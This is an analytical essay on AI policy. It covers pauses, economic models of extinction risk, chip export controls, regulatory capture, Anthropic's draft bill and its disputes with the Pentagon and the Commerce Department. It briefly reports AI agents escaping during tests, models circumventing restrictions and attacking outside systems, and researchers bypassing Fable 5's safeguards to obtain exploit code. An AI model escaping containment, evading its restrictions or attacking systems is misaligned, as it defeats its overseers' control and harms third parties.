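The argument relies on the burst of safety research that Bostrom expects, but he assumes its speed rather than measuring it. His models also put all the danger at the moment of launch. The incidents of 2026 suggest this is wrong, since OpenAI's agents escaped during a test and another OpenAI model got around its restrictions during training. A laboratory that has built AGI may not be able to study it safely for nine months, and rivals or spies could steal it during that time.

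A pause at the last minute also requires someone able and willing to stop. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new agency, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up, so it can't become permanent. But he admits that the leading developers are only a few months apart, and in some of his scenarios the best pause lasts more than a year. A pause longer than the lead would probably need a government order or an agreement between companies.

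### Economic growth and the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. The values economists place on preventing deaths imply that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so in this model people should use the AI.

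As people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable to them compared with extra consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the extra growth no longer makes up for the danger, and people should stop. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure as risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
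|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the danger is as bad as losing 12% of consumption from the start, and people should stop immediately in all three cases. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. Nobody can currently tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%, so the model can't show whether to stop. But it shows that people who agree about the danger can disagree sharply about AI because they value extra wealth differently. Poor people, for example, have more reason to take the gamble than rich people.

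Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction when people start using AI. With a risk aversion of 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1%, because people who already have a great deal gain little from having more. But if AI also halved the death rate, the limit for 10% growth would rise much further, to 29%.

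In both Bostrom's models and Jones's, large risks are therefore worth taking mainly because AI might let people live much longer. Neither gives much reason to hurry for the sake of better chatbots or higher profits. A government could also speed up medical uses of AI while slowing the most general systems, unless the medical advances require superintelligence.

In Jones's models, a 10% risk of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is much worse, because extinction would leave nobody to recover. Jones also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024), in an essay also called *The AI Dilemma*, added pauses to the model. A coding error affected the original results. With the corrected code, published in August 2025, some pauses were worthwhile.

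A later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025), takes the development of AI for granted and asks how much money to spend on making it safer. Jones begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's economic output because of a disease that would kill about 0.3% of those at risk. In the main version of his model:

- There is a 1% chance that AI causes extinction within about ten years.
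- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- An amount equal to a whole year's economic output would remove half of the part that can be removed.
- Each life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of economic output every year for the decade. In most of the other versions Jones tried, it was worth spending at least 1%, or about $850 a year for each American. The exceptions mostly combined a very low risk with spending that achieved little.

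If a slowdown cost the economy 1% of its output each year and reduced the risk as much as spending that amount on safety would, it would be worthwhile in most of the cases Jones considers. But a clumsy law might cost that much without giving anyone more money, staff or computing power for safety research. Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones's figures are stronger evidence that large sacrifices can be reasonable than that any particular sacrifice is reasonable.

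### American limits on AI chips

Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China. The export rules had obvious gaps, so they are a useful test of whether an imperfect restriction can still slow AI down.

The first rule, in October 2022, applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia kept the processing power of its restricted A100 chip, cut data exchange from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold it in China as the A800. It then sold a similarly modified version of a newer chip as the H800. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the model behind the reasoning system that made it famous. When officials banned the redesigned chips a year after the first rule, they stopped using data exchange speed as a criterion, so companies could no longer avoid the rule by slowing data exchange.

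Chips remain useful for years after they reach a country. In December 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China* reported that a Chinese satellite company had trained an image-analysis model on 16 A800s. Nvidia had sold no A800s since 2023, though it was unclear when the company had bought its chips.

Smugglers bring newer chips into China. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* (2026) describes three alleged schemes, involving $160 million worth of chips, $510 million worth of servers, and 74 servers worth about $40 million. In one, smugglers used dummy servers to fool American inspectors and a hairdryer to remove labels. Nvidia requires buyers of its best servers to accept inspections, but Nvidia and its customer Super Micro often leave the inspections to local salespeople, who have a reason not to find anything wrong.

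Together the three schemes involved about $710 million of equipment. At the price of the 74 servers, with eight chips in each, that would be roughly 10,000 chips, which according to Barnett is about the minimum for a frontier training run. The true total is probably higher, because prosecutors find only some of the smuggling. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive blamed a supply chain too complicated to track.

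Chinese companies could also legally rent the chips abroad. In January 2025, guests on the ChinaTalk podcast's *EMERGENCY EDITION* said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years. That was as much as Meta had worldwide in early 2024, and much of the new capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. An advanced Nvidia chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. If Chinese companies rented a tenth of the Malaysian capacity for AI, they could run about 200,000 such chips. Renting may therefore have weakened the controls far more than smuggling did.

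Officials took a long time to close this gap. The Biden administration published a rule that month that would have limited exports to dozens of countries, including India, Israel and Poland. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand* described a narrower draft in mid-2025, but the Commerce Department did not issue a replacement for the Biden rule until November 2026.

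The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also covers chips already abroad if a data centre starts using them in this way, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Most exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence too.

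A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres. These would be useful for running models but much less useful for training a large one, because training requires the chips to work together. The rule also depends on data centres finding out who really owns their customers, and it is too new for anyone to know how well they will do this.

The controls have not stopped Chinese developers from gaining on American ones. Abiri cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in the thirteen months to early 2025. The best Chinese models were still some months behind at the end of 2026, but they might have caught up completely without the controls. A comparison of the best models is also a poor measure of computing power, because a developer with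 fewer chips may train one excellent model but have less capacity left for experiments and customers.

American export controls probably made chips scarcer and more expensive in China, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to smuggle them in. This suggests that a rule can have large gaps and still slow down the people it is aimed at. The controls also gave China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, which could weaken any later agreement that relied on American control of the supply.

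The export controls on chips are much weaker evidence that slowing AI down makes it safer. They were meant to put China behind the United States, not to reduce the world's total computing power. Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, so most of the chips China didn't get probably went to other customers. The larger American lead would have lowered the risk only if American companies had used it to work on safety. Anthropic's delay of about six weeks and OpenAI's decision to shelve Astra are small examples of this.

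### Whether rivals make restraint futile

Many American officials and companies argue that, because the United States is competing with China, any safety rule that slows American developers helps a less careful rival to win. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for giving up safety rules now in the hope of gaining a lead and imposing rules later from a position of strength. Since each country fears the other, both give up their rules, and they may end up with the same gap between them as before but more dangerous AI.

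Abiri thinks the strategy makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation slows developers down a great deal, and the extra speed makes the country more secure overall, but he rejects all three claims.

He has the best evidence on the first point. If a rival can almost close a gap in thirteen months, a country that gives up its safety rules gains only a brief advantage. But a rival's speed is also a reason not to delay, because a country that stops for a year when its rival is six months behind may lose its lead and any influence that came with it.

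How much the United States loses by slowing down depends on how China has been catching up. If Chinese developers mostly copy American methods, they will have less to copy when American developers slow down, so both countries will slow down to some extent. If they mostly make their own discoveries, they will overtake the Americans. Both are probably partly true, and Chinese developers may rely more on their own discoveries as the gap closes.

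Abiri's case that regulation does little to slow innovation is weaker. He mentions that 67% of participants in a trial of the US government's framework for managing AI risk found it streamlined their work. But that framework is voluntary, so it is poor evidence about binding rules. He also cites a 15% increase in funding for financial technology companies that joined a "regulatory sandbox", where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, often with some of the usual rules relaxed. Investment in European AI grew by 80%, but AI was booming almost everywhere, so this doesn't show that European rules helped.

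On security, he argues that weaker rules would help enemies as much as friends. If a country stopped checking its models, for instance, terrorists could more easily get help with biological weapons, which would endanger that country as well as its rivals. This is a strong argument against dropping all safety rules, because a country's own AI can endanger it even if it wins the race. It is a weaker argument for a long national pause, since a rival's AI could endanger the same people.

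Abiri's argument therefore works best for rules that cause little delay. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. The 30-day review in the American AI Security Act would use up a sixth of that lead if it delayed progress by the full 30 days, and less if the developer could keep working during the review. A licensing process that took a year would use up the whole lead unless other countries slowed down too.

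Bostrom suggests that two countries at about the same stage of AI development could both suspend their large training runs for a limited period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. Hidden data centres would still be a problem, but inspectors at the known ones would not have to work out what the chips were doing, because an idle data centre uses far less electricity than one training a model or answering questions.

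## Whose interests AI regulation would serve

The race with China is a convenient argument for companies that want no rules and for officials who want military AI quickly. The argument may still be right, but it illustrates the worry that the people who shape any AI law will use it for their own ends. Companies could influence the rules to protect their profits, and the state could use them to punish critics or increase its control over citizens. Protecting against one of these dangers can make the other worse, because an agency powerful enough to resist the largest AI companies could also help a president ruin one of them.

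### Capture and its allies

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want because they care about it more than anyone else does. Suppose a rule is worth $300 million a year to three companies and costs 300 million people $2 each. The public loses twice as much as the companies gain. But each company gains $100 million, enough to justify spending heavily on lobbying, while few people would write to a senator over $2. Companies that don't exist yet can't lobby, even though they may have the most to lose.

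Bruce Yandle, another economist, added in 1983 that companies seeking favorable regulation do better with sincere allies. Baptists in the American South wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also gained because the laws closed their legal competitors. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the two groups never had to meet.

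R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies this theory to AI. Safety campaigners are the Baptists, and the leading developers are the bootleggers, who can afford compliance costs that would ruin a smaller rival. R Street thinks competition gives these developers a strong motive to support regulation. The price of AI models of a given quality has fallen by about 80% since 2023, and the lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind. Developers may also support a mild law because they expect a harsher one if they stay out of the debate.

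The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory explains who supports a rule, but not whether the rule is bad. In the 1980s DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support an international limit on them, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. The limit made DuPont money and also protected the ozone layer. A critic who claims that an AI law serves only the companies that profit from it has to show that the public would be better off without the law.

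### What people close to AI policy report

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with people who see AI lobbying closely, including a congressional staffer, academics and think tank staff, mostly in the United States. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about, so successful lobbying for a good law is not capture.

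The interviewers showed people a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards some problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and meet legislators | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote convenient research | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select facts | 9 |
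| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for experts and executives | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns, offer speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Stall standards bodies and agencies | 1 |

Companies can set the agenda for regulation by writing the first draft. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal AI law in June 2026, the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Later that year, AI companies commented on a Senate bill whose text the public couldn't read, though Semafor reported that advocacy groups also commented on it.

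Interviewees disagreed about how much it matters that people move between government and industry. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who had been critical of technology companies. He then co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. Another interviewee compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because most credible experts have ties to the industry or hope to work for it later.

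The counts show how many interviews raised a channel, not how much that channel changed any law. The list may also have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the interviews left out the people who knew most about the companies' aims. Because no rules for such models were yet in force, interviewees could only guess how companies would influence enforcement. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, and people with different views of what the public needs will disagree about whether a law fails to meet those needs.

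Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured. They worried more about how much influence companies had. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry organisations hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. This is good evidence that industry tried to influence policy, but not that it succeeded.

### Rules that are too weak, or too hard on rivals

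Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that companies would weaken regulation or prevent it. Only three discussed companies using rules against their competitors. One of the three thought the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since the cost of training already keeps small companies out. R Street fears almost the opposite, that safety rules will be strict and shut out challengers.

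The record so far fits the fear that companies will weaken AI rules better than the fear that they will use costly rules to keep out rivals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with rules abroad, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Companies that wanted to keep out rivals would have had a reason to support the strict bills. But Meta put $65 million into the 2026 elections, which the blogger thezvi describes as money against regulation, and later took back $25 million. Legislators may also have rejected the strict bills on their merits, so the pattern is only moderate evidence of industry influence.

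However, R Street's fear has become more plausible since the interviews. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that a newcomer could come close to the leaders with a fairly cheap final training run. If the cost of training no longer keeps challengers out, a licensing requirement that keeps them out is worth more to the leading companies.

A law can also require too little of the largest developers and still be expensive for smaller ones. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does. The company then has no new costs, while its competitors have to pay to catch up.

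An exemption for small developers removes much of this problem. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would cover only developers above a certain size, judged by their models, AI revenue and research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But the threshold doesn't stop one large developer from seeking rules that mainly hurt another. For example, a company that keeps its models on its own servers would lose nothing from a ban on releasing models for download.

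R Street would rely on competing private overseers instead, and cites credit-rating agencies as an example of how this can work. They are a poor example because, before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed, and were paid for those ratings by the banks selling the investments. Private overseers can be captured too, and Wei and colleagues include auditors and standards bodies among the likely targets.

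### Two readings of Anthropic's bill

In October 2026 the press learned that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill that would require the government to get a judge's order to stop a dangerous model. People who agreed that AI was dangerous interpreted the bill quite differently.

A generous reader would say that Anthropic asked for binding rules on itself. The draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model, and it would require developers to report models that break out of containment and reach outside systems. Anthropic's own models had recently attacked outside systems during tests. In September 2025, the company had also supported SB 53, a California law that made large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* quotes the company's explanation that AI advances "won't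 wait for consensus in Washington".

Critics saw a company protecting its business. thezvi objects in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill would override important state laws in return for a weak federal one. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety laws whom thezvi quotes, thinks the draft would also stop states from suspending a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. The federal judge would have to consider the harm a suspension does to the developer. In June Anthropic had said Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the company's own framework. Several critics thought the draft was weaker than that framework.

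Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left states in charge of matters such as child protection and liability, and took its definition of a catastrophe from California law. He argued that the power to halt a model is so substantial that courts should guard against its abuse. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law that puts no limits on state or federal regulation. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi answers that the government needs to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards.

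Anthropic's lobbying spending is useless for judging its motives. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. A company would do that whether it wanted to reduce AI risk or protect its profits. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is only slightly more informative, because the law mostly required things that the company already did.

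Choices that go against Anthropic's interests would be better evidence of its motives. Bullock noticed that the draft does not require the government to license outside evaluators, who could then compete to be the most lenient. Licensing would burden a careful developer little and make it harder for careless ones to hire a lenient evaluator, so a company that mainly cared about safety should want it. Cimino says Anthropic is working on ways to prevent "evaluator shopping" and will revise the language on state laws. If the next draft drops the override of state laws, or if Anthropic backs a stronger bill without one, self-interest will be a less convincing explanation.

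Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The leaked draft made it possible to compare public and private positions, and its override of state laws is the part that is hardest to explain by concern for the public. An override might help a bill pass, as Cimino implies, but a negotiator who offers that concession in the first draft has less to trade later.

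Anthropic may also have weakened the power to halt a model because it distrusted the Trump administration. Bullock thinks this could make sense even for someone who takes safety seriously, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse that power. Weakening it would protect Anthropic and any other company a president disliked, so the change may serve both Anthropic and the public. Anthropic's motive therefore does not settle whether the change is a good idea.

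Under the outcome test, Congress should judge the bill by its likely effects, whatever the motives behind it. Motives matter mainly when legislators can't evaluate a technical clause themselves and must decide how much to trust the company that wrote it.

### Why states exempt their own AI

A government has much the same reason as a company to take risks with AI, because it gets the advantage while everyone shares the danger. The problem is worse with military AI because secrecy hides mistakes, a rival's progress is always a reason to hurry, and the officials who would enforce a rule against the armed forces work for the same government. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the FRONTIER Act exempts lawful federal activity.

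There are decent reasons for some exemptions. If an army published the results of its safety tests, its enemies would learn where its weapons fail. That is a reason to report the results secretly to a court or a legislative committee, but not to skip the tests.

The US government has also tried to remove limits set by its suppliers. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. That leaves the law as the only limit, and much of the law is older than the technology. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

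Suppose a government wanted to watch 300 million people closely. If one analyst could follow 100 people and cost $100,000 a year, the programme would need three million analysts and $300 billion a year. If AI could do the work for $1 per person per month, it would cost $3.6 billion a year. Using AI would also remove a check on the government, because any of the analysts might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. Replacing soldiers and police with AI would remove the same check. In an essay that January, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and wanted firm limits on such uses in democracies as well as elsewhere.

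### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The contract terms always ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without a human decision. The Pentagon is not recorded as objecting until the autumn of 2025, when it asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for such work.

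The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that on 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use an emergency law to force it to provide Claude without the limits. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

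The Pentagon used two different laws to designate Anthropic a risk, so the company challenged it in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
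| Anthropic's chance to respond | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation lawful |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found the government's evidence weak. Its only justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The Pentagon had earlier given Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. By the time of the ruling, it had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. It had kept negotiating for a contract after the designation, which would be odd if it suspected the company of sabotage.

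The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority pointed to restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. In the majority's view, the Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

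The two courts were interpreting different laws, so both could be right about what a "supply chain risk" is. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the Washington case covers any person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and that the majority did not think this required a bad motive. But the rulings contradict each other on why the Pentagon acted. Trump's message and the threat to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude seem to fit Lin's account, though they also fit a crude attempt to win a negotiation. In either case, officials used a national security power to pressure a domestic company that had done nothing secret or hostile.

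In October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling against the broader bans stands.

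Hegseth made a fair point when he said that no supplier should have a veto over the armed forces, and most people who believe in civilian government would agree. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes, but she objected to penalties that went far beyond choosing another supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that under the Washington ruling the government might also designate as a supply chain risk a transport company that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

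### What restrains both

Leaving AI unregulated would not have protected Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute, because the government used existing procurement laws, one of them from 2018, rather than an AI law. It also threatened to use an emergency law. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that the state should have no new powers over AI. New powers could still make the state more dangerous, and the Washington ruling suggests that some courts will read them broadly when officials mention national security.

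Unregulated companies can also concentrate power. Voters can't remove the head of a company whose models run much of the economy or can find flaws in every bank's software. A company has no army of its own, but it could supply one to a government in return for favours. The alliance may be more dangerous than either partner alone, since each could protect the other from being held to account.

The public also cannot rely on companies to restrain the state. For about a year, Anthropic's contract terms were one of the main limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, but Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. A law would bind every supplier. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported in March that Senate Democrats were drafting such a law to limit fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass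 surveillance. If Congress passed it, neither a chief executive nor a defence secretary would set these limits alone.

Courts can restrain companies and officials, but they act slowly. Lin's final ruling came six months after the government acted, and Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to win. Judges are also most cautious about restraining the state when its power is greatest. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed one company's financial losses against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war.

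Disclosure makes the courts more useful. Lin could compare the government's memorandum with the dates of its actions and with its emails to Anthropic, and the comparison discredited the government's justification. If the law had let officials act without giving reasons, she would have had much less to examine. Publishing safety tests similarly opens companies to scrutiny, since journalists and rivals can check the results. Neither kind of disclosure helps much with secret military projects, unless judges or legislators with security clearances can inspect them.

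General rules also restrain officials. If a law requires every developer above a certain size to have its models tested, a president can't easily use it against one company without angering the others. A power to act against a named company is more tempting to abuse. The rest of the industry had reason to notice this in Anthropic's case, and trade associations and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting the company.

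### Whether simple rules are harder to capture

Every extra clause in a regulation gives lobbyists something to change, and the more technical the clause, the fewer outsiders will notice the change. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies "prefer to have fights in the … technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with an army about its own statistics, which the army knows far better than its critics. A simple rule is easier for the public to defend. If the law bans releasing a model without an outside test, for example, a newspaper can find out whether anyone has broken it.

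But companies can capture a simple rule too, if they lobby early enough. The 1977 sulphur rule for new American coal plants was simple, and it suited the mines that sold high-sulphur coal. A numerical threshold gives companies one obvious target for lobbying. Interviewees mentioned attempts to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would exceed it, and to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models.

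A short rule may also be harder to apply than it looks. Under the rule "The agency may block any model that poses an unacceptable risk," officials would have to decide what counts as unacceptable each time, and a company could lobby them over every model. The rule would also give a hostile government almost complete freedom to block models. The words "otherwise manipulate" gave the government similar freedom in Anthropic's case. A longer definition that required bad intent would probably have protected the company better.

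How hard a rule is to capture probably depends less on its length than on whether an outsider can tell if someone has broken it. A good example is a duty to report every case in which a model enters an outside system without permission. It needs no estimate of risk and no threshold that goes out of date, and an official can't easily waive it for a favoured company without the victims noticing. Companies would still argue about what counts as permission, but a judge who knows little about AI could settle that. A rule like this is much harder to write for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, because that decision depends on judgement, and a company can influence the people who make it.

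## What state action on advanced AI has achieved so far

Governments have now acted on frontier models often enough to check some predictions about imperfect regulators against events. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models for nearly three weeks. Officials acted quickly, in private and under a law written for other purposes, so the order is a good test of whether clumsy intervention can still do good. The other measures in force are milder and include voluntary government testing, a California disclosure law and EU rules for general-purpose models.

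No one can identify a catastrophe that any of these measures prevented. It is easier to check whether companies changed their behavior, and then ask whether those changes made anyone safer.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. According to the company, the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners who would use it to defend computer systems. It built Fable 5 for the public and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts.

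| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order for voluntary government tests of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them down for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
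| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could gain access to the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). His letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could have access, even inside the United States. Americans could in principle have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

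Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The administration's version, reported in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), is that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking ability of the more restricted model.

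Anthropic says the bypass was narrow and revealed nothing attackers could not get elsewhere. It repeated the work with weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could check its claims. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing office, later examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The bypass was therefore probably minor and not an emergency, although officials may have had intelligence that they did not share.

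They may also have had other motives. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman lists two other explanations people have offered. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other is that the administration was continuing its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

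### How officials made the decision

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the danger. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had first phoned to ask for Fable 5's removal within 90 minutes, also without giving details. Officials say that Anthropic dismissed their concerns and claimed Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. The source denies that there was a retreat and says executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

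Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable 5 before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. If so, officials reversed that decision three days after launch.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also denied acting on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

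The legal basis was shaky. The rule that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, but his letter covered all foreign nationals. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether using a model online counts as an export. The department has usually counted something as an export only when someone hands over the technology itself, such as source code, but a customer who types in a question receives only an answer. Officials could reply that a foreign company might copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough answers. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the controls a week later.

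Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. An American criminal could misuse a bypass as easily as a foreign spy could, but the controls applied only to foreigners. The order kept Americans out only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign.

Other developers could not know whether they would be next. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, and calls the order's breadth unprecedented. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of the House asked the department how it distinguished one advanced model from another.

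Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also objected that no developer can make a model immune to every bypass, so if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall, companies could release almost no new frontier models.

These are strong objections to how officials made the decision, but a secret order with a weak legal basis could still have stopped an attack. Under the outcome test, the bad process matters mainly for its effect on later behaviour. Companies that expect officials to react this way have a reason to share less about their models' weaknesses.

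### What the order gained and cost

The order could have been reasonable even if the bypass later turned out to be minor, because officials had to decide before they knew how serious it was. Suppose the shutdown cost users and Anthropic $3 billion, and a serious bypass would have led to $100 billion of damage from cyberattacks. If there was a 5% chance that the bypass was serious, the shutdown prevented $5 billion of expected damage, $2 billion more than it cost. If the chance was only 1%, it prevented $1 billion of expected damage and was a mistake.

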